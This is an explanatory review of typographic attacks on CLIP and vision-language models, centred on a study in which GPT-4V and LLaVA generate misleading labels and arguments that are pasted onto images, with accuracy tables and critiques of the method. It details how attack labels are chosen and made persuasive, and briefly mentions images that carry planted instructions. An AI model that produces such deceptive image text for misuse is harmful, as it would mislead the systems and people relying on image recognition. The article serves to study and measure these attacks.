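# Self-generated typographic attacks on vision-language models

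## Background: misleading text in images

A typographic attack places readable, misleading text in an image so that an AI model misidentifies what the image shows. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) found in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* that models that answer questions about images, such as OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open-source LLaVA, will write such text when asked. That text usually lowers accuracy more than a randomly chosen wrong label does. In the main test, the most harmful kind lowered the average accuracy of four models from 52.9% to 19.7%.

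Researchers first documented this weakness in CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Many systems that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVA, later used CLIP's image encoder, so how CLIP works matters for them too.

### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Given a batch of N images and N captions, CLIP had to predict which of the N × N possible pairings were real. Training raised the similarity between the vectors in the N real pairs and lowered it in the N² − N false ones. Each batch had 32,768 pairs,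 so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

A trained CLIP has no built-in list of categories. To sort pictures into dogs and pizzas, a user writes a caption for each ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a pizza"), and CLIP compares the picture with both. The closest caption is the answer. The probability of category *i* is

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(w_j, x)/\tau)}$$

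Here *x* is the picture's vector and *w_i* is the vector of the caption for category *i*. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and equals 1 when their directions match exactly. The number τ, which CLIP learns in training, sets how strongly small differences between cosines affect the result.

Small differences in similarity can change CLIP's probabilities a lot. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. In an invented example, a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.26 to the dog caption and 0.24 to the pizza caption. At the cap, that gap of 0.02 gives the dog caption about 7.4 times the weight of the pizza caption, or 88% of the probability if there are only two captions. If something in the picture then raises the pizza similarity to 0.28, CLIP gives 88% to the pizza caption, although the dog is as visible as before.

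A written word in an image can affect CLIP's score for a label just as the pictured object can, because CLIP compresses the whole image into one vector before making the comparison. Radford and colleagues list reading printed text among the skills that CLIP learned from matching images with captions, although nobody set out to teach it. CLIP probably learned this because captions often repeat words visible in the image, such as the name on a shop front or book cover, so an encoder that registers those words is better at matching. *Dyslexify* (2025), a paper on a later defence, likewise traces CLIP's vulnerability to its reliance on text as the training signal.

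### The first demonstrations

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested attacks with text as a line of research. Goh, Olah and colleagues published the results in March 2021 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which examines individual neurons inside CLIP's image encoder. Many of these neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Adding enough dollar signs to a photograph of a dog makes CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

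The team first tried this by putting wrong handwritten labels on common household items, which changed how CLIP classified them. The best-remembered picture shows an apple with a note reading "iPod", which CLIP recognised as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduced the picture at the time. Earlier attacks on image classifiers had mostly needed a computer to work out subtle changes to the pixels, but this one needs, in OpenAI's words, "no more technology than pen and paper".

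Handwritten notes do not give a failure rate, so Goh and colleagues also automated the attack by printing a word at the same eight places on every picture. The model originally gave one photograph of a chihuahua a score of 17.5% for "Chihuahua", the highest of any category. With "pizza" printed over the photograph eight times, it scored pizza at 83.7% and chihuahua at 1.5%.

They then ran chosen words over 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and counted a success whenever the top answer became the one that the attacker wanted. (Pictures that CLIP had already put in that category did not count.) The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. The word did not even have to be the name of the category:

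| Word on the picture | Wrong answer wanted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The team searched for words that worked, partly by inspecting neurons and partly by trying short category names one after another, so these rates reflect effective attacks and are a poor guide to the average one. The team measured the rates in the table with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained only on the image encoder's output) rather than with captions. Written words therefore already bias CLIP's image encoder, which is the part that later systems reuse.

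Goh and colleagues compared the effect to the Stroop test in psychology, where people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour. People slow down and make more mistakes. CLIP cannot slow down, and its error rate on the same material was very high. Its reading does have limits, though, as the team found no case in which it connected words in a non-Latin script with their meanings.

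CLIP apparently still detects an object when there is a word on it. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) added the word "dog" to a picture of a cat and gave CLIP a richer choice of captions, including ones that described an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it. CLIP then told the animal and the writing apart. The researchers conclude that the encoder extracts both, and that the trouble arises when each caption can mention only one. Adding captions is a limited remedy, since whoever writes them has to know or guess the attacker's word. The finding is more useful as a diagnosis, because if the image vector holds both the cat and the word, a better way of interpreting that vector might recover the right answer.

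### The random-class attack

The Boston group set out to outperform an attack method used in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023). Azuma and Matsui tried to protect CLIP by adding a specially trained token before each category name. To test this defence, they needed many attacked pictures, which they made using a method from an earlier defence called PAINT.

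In what Qraitem and colleagues call the random-class attack, the attacker shrinks the image until its shorter side measures 224 pixels and crops a square from the middle. The attacker then picks a label at random from the dataset's own list, excluding the correct one. This wrong label is called the deceiving class. The attacker prints it in one of three fonts, at a size between 20 and 40 points, in one of eight colours with a thin outline in another colour, at a random spot where the whole words stay visible.

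Azuma and Matsui applied the recipe to ten public datasets and measured how often CLIP still gave the right answer. Four of the ten, with the average for all ten, show how much the damage varied:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, random wrong label | Drop in percentage points | Drop relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general objects) | 62.02% | 39.10% | 22.92 | 37% |
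| Caltech101 (general objects) | 88.64% | 63.97% | 24.67 | 28% |
| OxfordPets (pet breeds) | 87.35% | 58.95% | 28.40 | 33% |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 58.72% | 21.02% | 37.70 | 64% |
| Average of all ten | 61.55% | 34.59% | 26.96 | 44% |

The last two columns show the same loss in absolute and relative terms. CLIP lost about 27 percentage points on average, which is 44% of its original accuracy. Neither figure is an attack success rate like the one Goh's team reported. If a tag reading "mouse" makes CLIP mistake a poodle for a terrier, accuracy falls even though the attacker didn't get the answer "mouse".

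Text added digitally to an image is a somewhat artificial threat, so Azuma and Matsui also took 1,000 photographs of real objects with written tags on them, covering 100 categories. CLIP classified 47.20% of them correctly.

The attack did the most damage on the dataset of car models. A plausible explanation is that two saloon cars look much alike and every wrong label in the dataset is also the name of a car, so a written word can easily change the prediction. In a dataset of general objects, a randomly chosen label may well be implausible, such as "pizza" on a dog. If this explanation is right, the choice of wrong label should matter a good deal, and choosing it at random makes the attack much weaker than it could be. Random labels were reasonable in a paper meant to test a defence, but they meant that nobody had tried to make the standard attack strong.

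Qraitem and colleagues start from this gap. In their example, the random-class attack might label a golden retriever "hound", but a model may be more likely to confuse retrievers with another breed. Human intuition is also unreliable. A person would hardly think of a computer desk and a monitor as similar, but a model may confuse them because they appear together so often. The researchers therefore propose asking the model itself which class it is most likely to confuse with the correct one.

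### From matching captions to answering questions

CLIP only scores captions that someone else has written. A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes an image and a written question or instruction and answers in words, so it can be both the target of an attack and a source of the misleading text.

LLaVA has one of the simplest designs. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced its first version, which has three parts. A visual encoder, the image half of CLIP, turns the image into numbers. A connector, which is a single matrix, converts the encoder's output into vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, receives the converted image as though it were words at the start of the conversation.

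*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, describes two stages of training. In the first, the developers train only the connector, using captioned images, until the language model can reproduce the captions from the converted images. In the second, they train the connector and parts of the language model on a large set of instructions and answers about images, many of them written by GPT-4. They do not train the CLIP encoder in either stage, so any effect a written word has on that encoder passes into LLaVA unchanged.

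What happens after the encoder is quite different, and in early 2024 one could argue from the difference in either direction.

It was reasonable to expect this weakness to shrink in LLaVA. Its language model receives a grid of vectors, each tied to a part of the image, rather than one vector for the whole picture, so the animal and the tag can in principle stay separate. It can also answer that the picture shows a cat with the word "dog" on it, instead of choosing between two bare captions. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this. With the same visual encoder, LLaVA could partly distinguish the content of a picture from the added text where CLIP, with its usual short captions, could not.

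But an LVLM is also a better reader. CLIP responds to a word or a short phrase, whereas a language model can follow a full sentence, including one that gives a reason why the thing in the picture is not what it looks like. Better reading means more material for an attacker to work with. Cheng and colleagues also showed typographic attacks succeeding against GPT-4V, Google's Bard, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, another open-source LVLM, so the newer design had certainly not removed the problem. For object recognition they too had drawn the wrong word at random. How these models would cope with a well-chosen label, or with a label and an argument for it, remained to be tested. (Text in an image can also carry instructions, such as an order to disregard the user's question, but obeying a planted instruction is a different problem from mislabelling an object.)

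### The Boston University paper

Maan Qraitem, Nazia Tasnim, Piotr Teterwak, Kate Saenko and Bryan Plummer, all of Boston University, first posted their paper on 1 February 2024. That version contained only one new attack, a wrong label and a sentence arguing for it, which GPT-4V generates when asked to recommend an attack. A revision on 16 February kept this "descriptive" attack and added a simpler "class-based" one, which uses only the wrong label judged most similar to the true one. The group calls both self-generated attacks. A third version, posted on 13 February 2025, renamed the descriptive attack "reasoned".

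In between, the group presented the work as *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Text* at a workshop on multimodal algorithmic reasoning at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

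## How a model supplies the attack text, and how the attack is tested

### What counts as an attack

Qraitem and colleagues start from a dataset of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an image and *y* is its true label. An attack takes one pair, chooses a deceiving class *ŷ* that differs from *y*, and returns an altered image *x̂* that carries the wrong label:

$$(x, y) \;\longmapsto\; \hat{x} = \mathrm{paste}(x, \hat{y}), \qquad \hat{y} \neq y$$

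By their definition, the attack succeeds when the model answers *ŷ* because it relies on the pasted text instead of the visual content. The attacker's main decisions are which *ŷ* to use and whether to write anything beside it.

The random-class attack picks *ŷ* at random. Qraitem and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the image to be attacked, so the attacker can't improve on this by running the target model over a large labelled dataset, counting which breeds it mistakes for golden retrievers, and using the most common one. A model that already contains a good deal of information about breeds and car makes gives the attacker an easy way to guess which mistakes are likely.

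### The class-based attack

The class-based attack adds a single label and nothing else. In symbols, it uses

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \neq y} \; s(c, y)$$

where *s*(*c*, *y*) stands for how similar some source considers label *c* to be to the true label *y*. The researchers tried three sources.

- **LLaVA 1.5**, a later version of LLaVA, sees the image and names the most similar class. It can in principle take account of the particular photograph, such as the angle of a car or the colour of a flower.
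- **A language model alone** gets no image. It has to rely on what it has learned from text about the category, so it has no reason to treat two photographs of the same breed differently.
- **CLIP** supplies similarity scores, and the attacker takes the highest-scoring label other than the true one. Here *s* is an actual number. With the other two sources, nobody computes a score and the model simply names a class.

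Comparing labels from the language model with labels from LLaVA shows whether seeing the picture helps in choosing an attack label. If the language model's labels were as effective as LLaVA's, general knowledge of the category would be enough. CLIP is a useful third source because LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. Two classes that CLIP scores as nearly alike may also be hard for LLaVA to tell apart, even if a language model would not rate them as similar.

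The class-based method starts from the true label. If the image shows a golden retriever, for example, the attacker already knows the breed and asks only what else the dog could be mistaken for. The model supplying the text therefore doesn't have to recognise the dog, which is often harder than suggesting a similar class.

### The descriptive attack

For the descriptive attack, the researchers show GPT-4V an image and prompt it to recommend a typographic attack. GPT-4V returns a wrong label and a sentence supporting it, and the researchers write both on the image.

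In one of the paper's examples, the attack text calls a photographed Volkswagen an Audi and adds a sentence that explains away the car's old look. Without that sentence, a model that compared the label with the picture would have some reason to doubt the label, since the car looks too old for it. By explaining the mismatch, the attack exploits an LVLM's ability to follow an argument.

GPT-4V was the only LVLM that could produce descriptive attacks. The open models tested did not answer the request and often just described the image. This is probably because the request combines several tasks. The model has to understand what a typographic attack is, find a believable wrong label, and argue for it. Naming a similar class is much simpler, and LLaVA 1.5 could do it. The researchers also had a language model write descriptive attacks without seeing the image, so that, as with the class-based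 attack, attacks written with and without the image could be compared.

Accounts differ on what information GPT-4V was given when it wrote the attack text. The first version of the paper describes a prompt about a given image and does not mention the true label. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as giving the model an image, a question and the answer. The language model that works without the image must be given the true label, since it has no other information about what the picture shows.

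Qraitem and colleagues released their evaluation code on 16 February 2024. The code for generating attacks was still on their to-do list that August, when an index of open-source projects last copied the page. With that release, an outside group could repeat the scoring but would have to rebuild the attack generation from the paper's description.

### Where the text goes

Earlier tests put the wrong label at a random spot on the picture, where it can hide a detail the model needs. On a photograph of a car, for example, the text may cover the maker's badge. If the model then gets the make wrong, nobody can tell whether the label or the hidden badge caused the error.

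Qraitem and colleagues put the text in white bands added above and below the image, so it doesn't cover any of the photo. A drop in accuracy therefore cannot come from the text hiding relevant parts of the image. The bands also have room for a full sentence, which would cover much of a small image if written over it.

The white bands make the attack text unusually easy to read. Text on a plain white background is clearer than a word in coloured letters across a patterned bonnet, and it looks somewhat like a caption, which a model may have learned to rely on. So the test may give attacks a new unfair advantage, even though it removes one that the older attacks had. This matters less when comparing attacks with each other, because they all get the same bands.

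### The question

Each model receives the altered image and a multiple-choice question. For the car dataset, the question asks the model to choose the pictured car from a numbered list and reply with only a number. The researchers shuffle the options so that a model that tends to answer "(1)" gains no advantage.

The first version of the paper, which covered only three datasets, offered two answer options, the true label and the deceiving class of the attack under test. With this format, the difficulty of the question depends on the attack. If the random method gives a pickup truck as the alternative to a Volkswagen saloon, and GPT-4V gives an Audi saloon, the second question is harder even without added text. A lower score on it would partly reflect the harder choice, and the two-option format cannot separate that from the effect of the text.

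The later test lists the true label together with the deceiving classes from every attack method. The options are then the same whether the image carries a random label, a well-chosen one or no text. This improves on the earlier test because any difference in results between two attacks on the same image must come from the text on it.

The number of answer options also affects what a score means. The results cover six kinds of attack text: random labels, class-based labels from three sources, and descriptive attacks from two. If all six name different classes, the question has seven options, including the correct one, and guessing is right about 14% of the time. If three of the six agree on a label and the list shows it once, only five options remain and guessing is right 20% of the time. In the two-option test, guessing was right 50% of the time. The same accuracy can therefore be above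 chance in one version of the paper and below chance in the other.

The scoring checks only whether the answer contains the number of the true label. A wrong answer counts as an error even if it is not *ŷ*, and a reply with no usable number would too. This could make a model that is bad at following instructions look easier to deceive than it is, so its score on pictures without added text matters as a baseline.

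### The pictures and the models

The five datasets contain pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. Their categories are narrow, so the task is to name the breed of a dog or the model of a car, not just to recognise a dog or a car. A label picked at random is therefore already fairly plausible, and the new attacks have to beat it. But the test cannot show how much a well-chosen label would help on everyday objects.

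The researchers used at most 1,000 test images from each dataset, a limit related to the cost of running GPT-4V. Each image is tested with six kinds of attack text and once unaltered, so 1,000 images require 7,000 questions per model, and five datasets require up to 35,000. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to detect big effects. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so a gap of one or two points between attacks on a single dataset is weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

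The researchers put the questions to four models: GPT-4V, LLaVA 1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. GPT-4V was closed and available to them only through OpenAI's paid interface. The other three were open and similar in design. InstructBLIP's developers trained it on hand-picked instruction templates, while the developers of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 used a conversational model to turn image captions into training instructions.

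None of the attacks requires access to the target model's internals, so the same altered images can be used to test all four models, including the closed one. The attacker needs a picture, a source of text and a way to add that text to the picture.

### Which attacks are self-generated

In most of the test, one model supplied the attack text and a different model answered the question, although the name "self-generated" suggests that each model wrote the text that later misled it. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Text*, the workshop version, also describes both attacks as ones a model generates against itself.

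| Attack text | Source | Target for which it is a self-attack |
|---|---|---|
| Similar label | LLaVA 1.5, shown the image | LLaVA 1.5 |
| Similar label | Language model alone | None |
| Similar label | CLIP similarity | None |
| Wrong label and argument | GPT-4V, shown the image | GPT-4V |
| Wrong label and argument | Language model alone | None |

Five sources of text and four target models make 20 pairings. Only two are literally self-attacks, in which LLaVA is tested on its own labels and GPT-4V on its own descriptions. The other 18, including all those with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 as the target, test transfer, meaning whether text from one source also works on a different model.

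Transfer is arguably the more worrying property in practice, because an attacker can use one capable model to write text that works on many others, without knowing which model will process the image. But transfer is weak evidence that a model is especially vulnerable to text it wrote itself. Showing that would require evidence that GPT-4V's text harms GPT-4V's performance more than equally good text from another source does. That comparison is hard to make here because no other LVLM could write descriptive attacks.

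Even the two true self-attacks involve no self-deception in the ordinary sense. The model helps write a misleading label in one exchange and answers a question about a picture containing that label in another. The second prompt does not indicate where the text came from. A person who forgot writing a false label and later found it would be in a similar position.

### What the design leaves out

Real users mostly ask open questions, such as "What car is this?", without listing possible answers. It is hard to predict whether the attacks would do better or worse in that setting. The list helps the attacker because the deceiving class appears both on the image and among the options. Chung and colleagues argue that typographic attacks work by this kind of match, in which the model connects words in the image with words in the prompt and gives the connection more weight than what the picture shows.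 The instruction to reply with a number also prevents the most sensible answer, which is that the picture shows a Volkswagen with a caption calling it an Audi. But the list also helps the model by always including the right answer. A model that would never have produced the exact name of an aircraft may recognise it among seven options.

The white bands are also unlike most text that a camera would record. Words in a street appear on signs, vehicles and clothing, at odd angles and in poor light, and they often suit their surroundings. Chung and colleagues therefore place misleading text on buildings, roads and vehicles in traffic scenes. Text in a band is easier to read but also easier to remove. A program that crops white margins before passing the image on would defeat every attack in the Boston test without any change to the model, but it would not remove a false sign on a building.

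Finally, the class-based attack assumes that the attacker knows the true label. This is no obstacle for someone who photographs their own car, but someone who wants to alter thousands of unlabelled pictures automatically would first need a model to identify each object. The model's mistakes would carry over into the attack. If it mistook a Volkswagen for an Audi and then looked for the most similar other make, it might well choose Volkswagen, and the attacker would put the correct label on the picture.

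## How much accuracy the attacks removed

Every new attack lowered average accuracy more than random labels did, and GPT-4V's descriptions lowered it the most. The table shows each model's accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, from the second version of the paper by Qraitem and colleagues.

| Text on the image | GPT-4V | LLaVA 1.5 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
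| None | 72.7% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 27.7% | 52.9% |
| Random label | 66.0% | 27.3% | 26.8% | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| Similar label, from a language model alone | 57.8% | 18.2% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 30.9% |
| Similar label, from LLaVA | 50.9% | 13.2% | 22.2% | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Similar label, from CLIP | 38.9% | 18.3% | 20.6% | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| Label and sentence, from a language model alone | 58.1% | 11.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% | 26.8% |
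| Label and sentence, from GPT-4V | 31.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 19.7% |

Random labels lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 23.5 percentage points and InstructBLIP's by 33.4, more than half of the 40.9 and 45.3 points the two models lost to GPT-4V's descriptions. GPT-4V itself lost only 6.7 points to random labels but 40.9 to its own descriptions, about six times as much. Testing with random labels alone would have made GPT-4V, the strongest of the four models, look much safer than it was. Qraitem and colleagues think GPT-4V's better reasoning makes a random label less likely to deceive it.

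### Why one abstract has 33% and another 60%

The abstract of the second version reports that self-generated attacks reduce classification performance "by up to 33%". The abstract of the workshop version, *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Text*, gives the reduction as "up to 60% of the baseline performance". A reader who sees both figures could conclude that the attacks became almost twice as strong.

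More likely, the two abstracts report much the same result in different units. Average accuracy fell from 52.9% to 19.7%, which is a drop of 33 percentage points, or 63% of the starting accuracy. The workshop abstract's 60% is also a relative drop, since it is described as a share "of the baseline performance". It is reasonable to infer that the 60% comes from the same measurements, because Qraitem lists the original paper and the workshop paper as a single publication.

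The words "up to" are also misleading, because 33 points is an average over four models, one of which, MiniGPT-4, was hardly affected by the attacks. Average accuracy for the other three falls from 61.2% to 18.9%, a loss of 42 points. The largest losses for one model on one dataset are 58 points. For example, LLaVA's accuracy on cars fell from 69.0% to 10.8% when the image carried GPT-4V's descriptions.

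Qraitem and colleagues also mix the two units when they rank the models by robustness. The next table compares their figures with both kinds of loss, using the attack that lowered each model's accuracy most.

| Model | Loss in percentage points | Loss relative to start | Loss given in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 5.3 | 19% | about 16% |
| GPT-4V | 40.9 | 56% | 41% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.3 | 77% | 80% |
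| LLaVA 1.5 | 40.9 | 81% | 80% |

GPT-4V's 41% is a loss in percentage points, while the 80% for LLaVA and InstructBLIP is a relative loss. The figure for MiniGPT-4 matches neither column. GPT-4V is still more robust than LLaVA and InstructBLIP when all three are compared by relative loss, but the gap is much narrower than 41% against 80%. In percentage points, GPT-4V and LLaVA lost the same amount.

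The paper's figures for the advantage of one attack over another also differ slightly from its main table. The researchers put the advantage of the new attacks over random labels at 18% in the introduction and 15% in the results. They put the advantage of descriptions over the best class-based attack at 5%. The averages in the table give 16.7 and 6.2 points, respectively. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion, but the table is the better source for anyone quoting the paper.

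### Wrong answers, guesses and successful attacks

The scores above measure accuracy, not attack success, and the models make many mistakes without any attack. LLaVA got about half of the unaltered images wrong.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how often the text decided the answer. Suppose it does so on a share *f* of the images, that this happens equally often whether or not the model would otherwise have been right, and that the text has no effect on the rest. If *A*₀ is the accuracy without text and *A* the accuracy under attack, then

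$$A = (1 - f)\,A_0, \qquad f = 1 - \frac{A}{A_0}$$

On these assumptions, *f* equals the relative drop, so GPT-4V's descriptions determined the answer on 81% of images for LLaVA and 56% for GPT-4V itself. The true shares could be higher, because a model is probably easier to mislead when it is already unsure, or lower, if the extra text sometimes led the model to choose a third option. Counting how often each model chose the deceiving class would have resolved this uncertainty.

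LLaVA scored 9.9% when GPT-4V's descriptions were on the images, below the 14% or more that random guessing would give. Chance can't explain the gap, since the score is based on up to 5,000 images. Unusable replies are an unlikely cause, because LLaVA scored 50.8% on the same questions without the text. The text most likely steered it towards a wrong option.

InstructBLIP's 14.9% accuracy with GPT-4V's descriptions is harder to interpret. Guessing among seven options would produce almost exactly that score, but a model that followed the text on three-quarters of the images and answered as usual on the rest would also score about 15%. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer.

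MiniGPT-4 lost the least accuracy by far, 5 points compared with GPT-4V's 41, but it hardly recognised the objects to begin with and so had little accuracy to lose. It scored only 27.7% with no text on the images. On aircraft and flowers it scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Measured from a guessing level of 14%, MiniGPT-4 lost about 40% of its advantage over chance, and GPT-4V lost 70%. MiniGPT-4 still appears more robust on this measure, but by a much smaller margin.

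Qraitem and colleagues instead suggest that MiniGPT-4 lost little accuracy on average because it reads text in images poorly and so is less likely to use it. The results for individual datasets partly support this. On cars and food, MiniGPT-4 started at about 33%, so it had room to fall, but GPT-4V's descriptions lowered its accuracy by only about three points. On pets, though, the same attack lowered its accuracy from 31.9% to 19.4%, and random labels alone lowered it by seven points, so it can evidently read some labels. Its low starting accuracy and poor reading probably both contribute to the small average loss, and neither is a desirable form of robustness.

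### The label and the sentence

The descriptive attack uses a different wrong label and adds an argument for it. Against GPT-4V, a well-chosen label alone can do much of the damage. The model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.0% with a random label, to 50.9% with a label chosen by LLaVA and to 38.9% with one chosen by CLIP. The full descriptive attack, with GPT-4V's own label and sentence, lowered accuracy to 31.8%, so the drop from CLIP's label alone was 83% as large.

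That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description, since GPT-4V and CLIP may have chosen different deceiving classes. Qraitem and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which each image carried a deceiving class alone, with a description written for another image, or with the description written for that image. The matching description lowered accuracy most for every model, so it adds to the effect of the deceiving class.

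For GPT-4V, adding the description from another image had almost the same effect as adding no description, but for the other three models it lowered accuracy more than the label alone did. The researchers suggest that GPT-4V can notice when a description doesn't fit the image. The other models seem less discriminating, and more misleading text alone may be enough to sway them. If so, their loss of accuracy is weak evidence that they follow the argument.

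The results for attacks written without the image fit this explanation. GPT-4V scored 58.1% against descriptions written by a language model alone, about the same as its 57.8% against plain labels from a language model. When GPT-4V wrote the descriptions with access to the image, its score fell to 31.8%. The other three models' scores differed by less than two points between descriptions written with and without the image.

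The attacks' effect on GPT-4V varied by dataset. On pets, descriptions written without the image reduced its accuracy to 48.4%, compared with 65.2% for a language model's plain labels. The descriptions were less effective than the plain labels on flowers (66.3% against 56.8%) and food (75.1% against 68.1%). On food, they reduced accuracy only slightly more than random labels, which left it at 77.6%. A poorly fitting sentence may give a capable model a reason to distrust the label beside it, although different choices of label could also explain the pattern.

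### Results by dataset

The order of the main attacks is the same in all five datasets when one averages the four models:

| Dataset | No text | Random label | CLIP's label | GPT-4V's description | Relative loss, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 29.1% | 18.4% | 12.3% | 9.4% | 68% |
| Cars | 67.1% | 50.9% | 42.7% | 29.1% | 57% |
| Flowers | 45.3% | 27.4% | 18.2% | 14.5% | 68% |
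| Food | 66.0% | 50.7% | 33.0% | 29.1% | 56% |
| Pets | 56.8% | 34.8% | 23.3% | 16.6% | 71% |

Accuracy on aircraft fell the least in percentage points, about 20, but this was one of the larger relative losses because the models were bad at naming aircraft even before the attacks.

Random labels removed only 24% of the four models' accuracy on cars on average, less than on aircraft, flowers or pets. This is surprising because in Azuma and Matsui's earlier test, random labels removed 64% of CLIP's accuracy on cars, well above its average loss. The question format may be one reason. CLIP had to choose among all 196 car models, many of them nearly identical, whereas the four models here chose from a list of at most seven. A random label from a short list is more likely to name a car that looks clearly different from the one pictured.

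Qraitem and colleagues describe their attacks as consistently more effective than random labels, which is true of the averages for each dataset but not of every individual model. On aircraft, random labels lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy to 4.7%, further than CLIP's labels (6.2%) or GPT-4V's descriptions (5.3%), though not as far as LLaVA's labels (4.0%). These scores are all so close to zero that their order means little. InstructBLIP also did slightly worse on flowers with random labels (15.5%) than with LLaVA's (16.4%).

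GPT-4V was an exception on food, where CLIP's labels lowered its accuracy to 45.5% and its own descriptions lowered it only to 48.8%. A gap of three points on 1,000 images could be chance, but there is no sign that the descriptions worked better. On pets, the descriptions lowered accuracy to 29.1%, almost 13 points below the 41.8% with CLIP's labels. GPT-4V's descriptions would be a good choice for an attacker who could use only one method, but CLIP is a cheap alternative and sometimes works equally well.

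### Do the models fool themselves?

These results show that models can write effective attacks. The title suggests the stronger claim that a model can find its own weak points, but the evidence for this is mixed.

LLaVA provides the best evidence that a model is especially good at choosing labels that mislead itself. Its own labels lowered its accuracy to 13.2%, compared with 18.3% for CLIP's labels and 18.2% for labels from a language model alone. They reduced its accuracy more than CLIP's labels did on all five datasets, by as much as ten points on cars. But CLIP's labels were slightly more effective than LLaVA's against InstructBLIP, lowering its accuracy to 20.6% rather than 22.2%, and they lowered GPT-4V's accuracy by 12 points more. If LLaVA were simply better than CLIP at choosing misleading labels, its labels should have been more effective against those models too.

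LLaVA's labels lowered accuracy by 5.0 points more than the language model's did when LLaVA was the target, and by 6.9 points more when GPT-4V was. By this comparison, LLaVA's labels are not especially effective against LLaVA itself. Seeing the image may simply help LLaVA pick a wrong label that suits the image.

Even if LLaVA has a real advantage in attacking itself, that advantage need not come from any knowledge of its own weaknesses. If training left LLaVA with a strong association between two dog breeds, that association might lead it both to name the second breed when asked for one similar to the first, and to misidentify an image of the first breed when the second breed's name is written on it. One could test this by checking whether the labels LLaVA suggests match its mistakes on unaltered images, and whether they match its own mistakes better than those of other models.

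GPT-4V's own descriptions, written with the image in view, lowered its accuracy by 26 points more than descriptions written without the image. For every other model, the two kinds were almost equally harmful. GPT-4V's result looks like stronger evidence that a model is especially vulnerable to its own text, but there is another explanation. LLaVA and InstructBLIP already had little accuracy left to lose, and GPT-4V was the only model that seemed to check whether a description fitted the image, so text written with the image in view would affect GPT-4V most no matter who wrote it.

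CLIP's labels support this more ordinary explanation. They lowered GPT-4V's accuracy by 19 points more than the language model's labels did, but were hardly more harmful to LLaVA or InstructBLIP. CLIP supplied only a measure of similarity, with no information about how GPT-4V works, so a plausible wrong label seems to be enough to produce a large effect mostly confined to GPT-4V.

Qraitem and colleagues asked GPT-4V for the attack that would most confuse GPT-4V itself. A useful check would be to ask it for text that would confuse another model and see whether the result differed. A better experiment would have two models of similar ability write descriptions for the same images, then have each model answer questions about both sets. If each model did unusually badly on its own text, even after adjusting for differences in how well the models write attacks and how easily they are fooled, that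 would be evidence of self-knowledge.

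## Later tests, newer models and defences

### Repeating the attacks

No published study appears to have run that comparison, but in *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) later tested self-generated text on newer models. They needed difficult images to test a defence, so they used 4,662 attacked pictures from the Boston benchmark, plus two other collections. One of these two has handwritten words unrelated to the object, and the other has misleading text composed to suit the scene. The table shows how often four models still answered correctly.

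| Model | Unrelated handwritten words | Text composed to suit the scene | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the questions. Naming an aircraft model is harder than telling a clock from a taxi, and Lu and colleagues give no separate score for the Boston pictures without added text. One of their smaller experiments allows a rough estimate, though. It used 200 pictures from each of the three collections, and Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.92% on the clean versions. Even if both models had been perfect on the other two collections, they would have needed

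$$3 \times 88.92\% - 2 \times 100\% \approx 67\%$$

on the Boston pictures to reach that average. On the full set of attacked pictures, the same two models averaged 14%. The text therefore cost them about 50 percentage points or more, nearly four-fifths of their accuracy. LLaVA 1.5 lost 81% in 2024, so these newer open models seem to be hardly any more robust.

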